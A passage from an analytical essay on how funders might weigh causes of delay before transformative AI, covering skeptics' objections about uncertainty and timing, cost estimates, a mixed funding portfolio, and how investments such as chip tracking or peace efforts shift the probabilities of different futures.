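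Skeptics answer that the causes are too uncertain to plan around, and they have good evidence for the uncertainty. *Speedrun*, a short assessment of trial runs for scaling up emergency food, gives a rough estimate of $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. Its 70 percent confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, more than a thousandfold range. A ranking that depends on such an estimate being right is unreliable.

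A foundation that ignores the causes of delay and repeats last year's budget is still implicitly assuming that trade, aid and politics will stay much as they are. Ord's list of mistakes includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Funders don't need exact probabilities either. In the example, they only need to judge whether catastrophes make up more or less than about 5 percent of late futures, and if they can't tell, they have a good reason to fund some of each.

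The skeptics have a stronger case about timing. Waiting for evidence loses little when a decision is easy to postpone, as with malaria nets that need replacing every three years. But Forethought warns that delaying some late-world work would do harm. A research field needs students, who become experienced staff only years later, and a crop variety needs several growing seasons of tests. Starting such work modestly now would keep the option of expanding it later. Ord told his interviewer, Wiblin, that governments should similarly prepare for early AI while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

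A mix of broad work and a few cheap targeted projects therefore seems better than any of these positions alone. Most of the money would go to things like surveillance and clinics. Smaller sums would fund food plans, contacts between Chinese and American researchers, or designs for inspecting data centers, all of which would be hard to arrange in a hurry.

### Investments that change the odds

The weighted sum uses a fixed probability for each cause, but some investments change those probabilities. The main purpose of nuclear risk reduction, for example, is to make nuclear war less likely. Its value after a nuclear war is low in the table because most of its benefit lies in the futures where the war never happens.

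We can estimate this benefit separately by multiplying the change in the chance of an event by the harm the event would do. Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a war between the US and China over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion. At that cost, cutting the chance of such a war by less than one in a million would be enough to cover Carnegie's $8.2 million in grants, even without counting the deaths. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a clumsy project could just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. The calculation is a reason to look hard for good projects in this field, but it can't be used to identify them.

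Making one cause of delay less likely also changes the mix of late futures. In the illustrative figures, halving the chance of a damaging war over Taiwan, from 10 to 5 percent, would cut the chance of late arrival from 25 to 23.5 percent. The war's share of late futures would fall from 12 percent to about 6, so preparations for a postwar world would be worth roughly half as much. If a donor funds both peace efforts and postwar planning, success in the peace efforts would make the planning less useful.

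AI governance can have the opposite effect. Better methods of tracking chips would make a treaty easier to verify and so more likely. If they raised the chance of serious restraint from 10 to 20 percent, and the added 10 points came from futures with no serious obstacle, restraint would account for about 28 percent of late futures instead of 16. Safety research would then become more valuable too, because it is especially useful under a treaty.

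Some investments would make transformative AI arrive sooner. New power plants would help to end an electricity shortage, and chip-packaging plants outside Taiwan would shorten the delay caused by a war there. People who want more time before transformative AI should count the earlier arrival as a drawback, though few would want blackouts or a war to be the cause of the delay.
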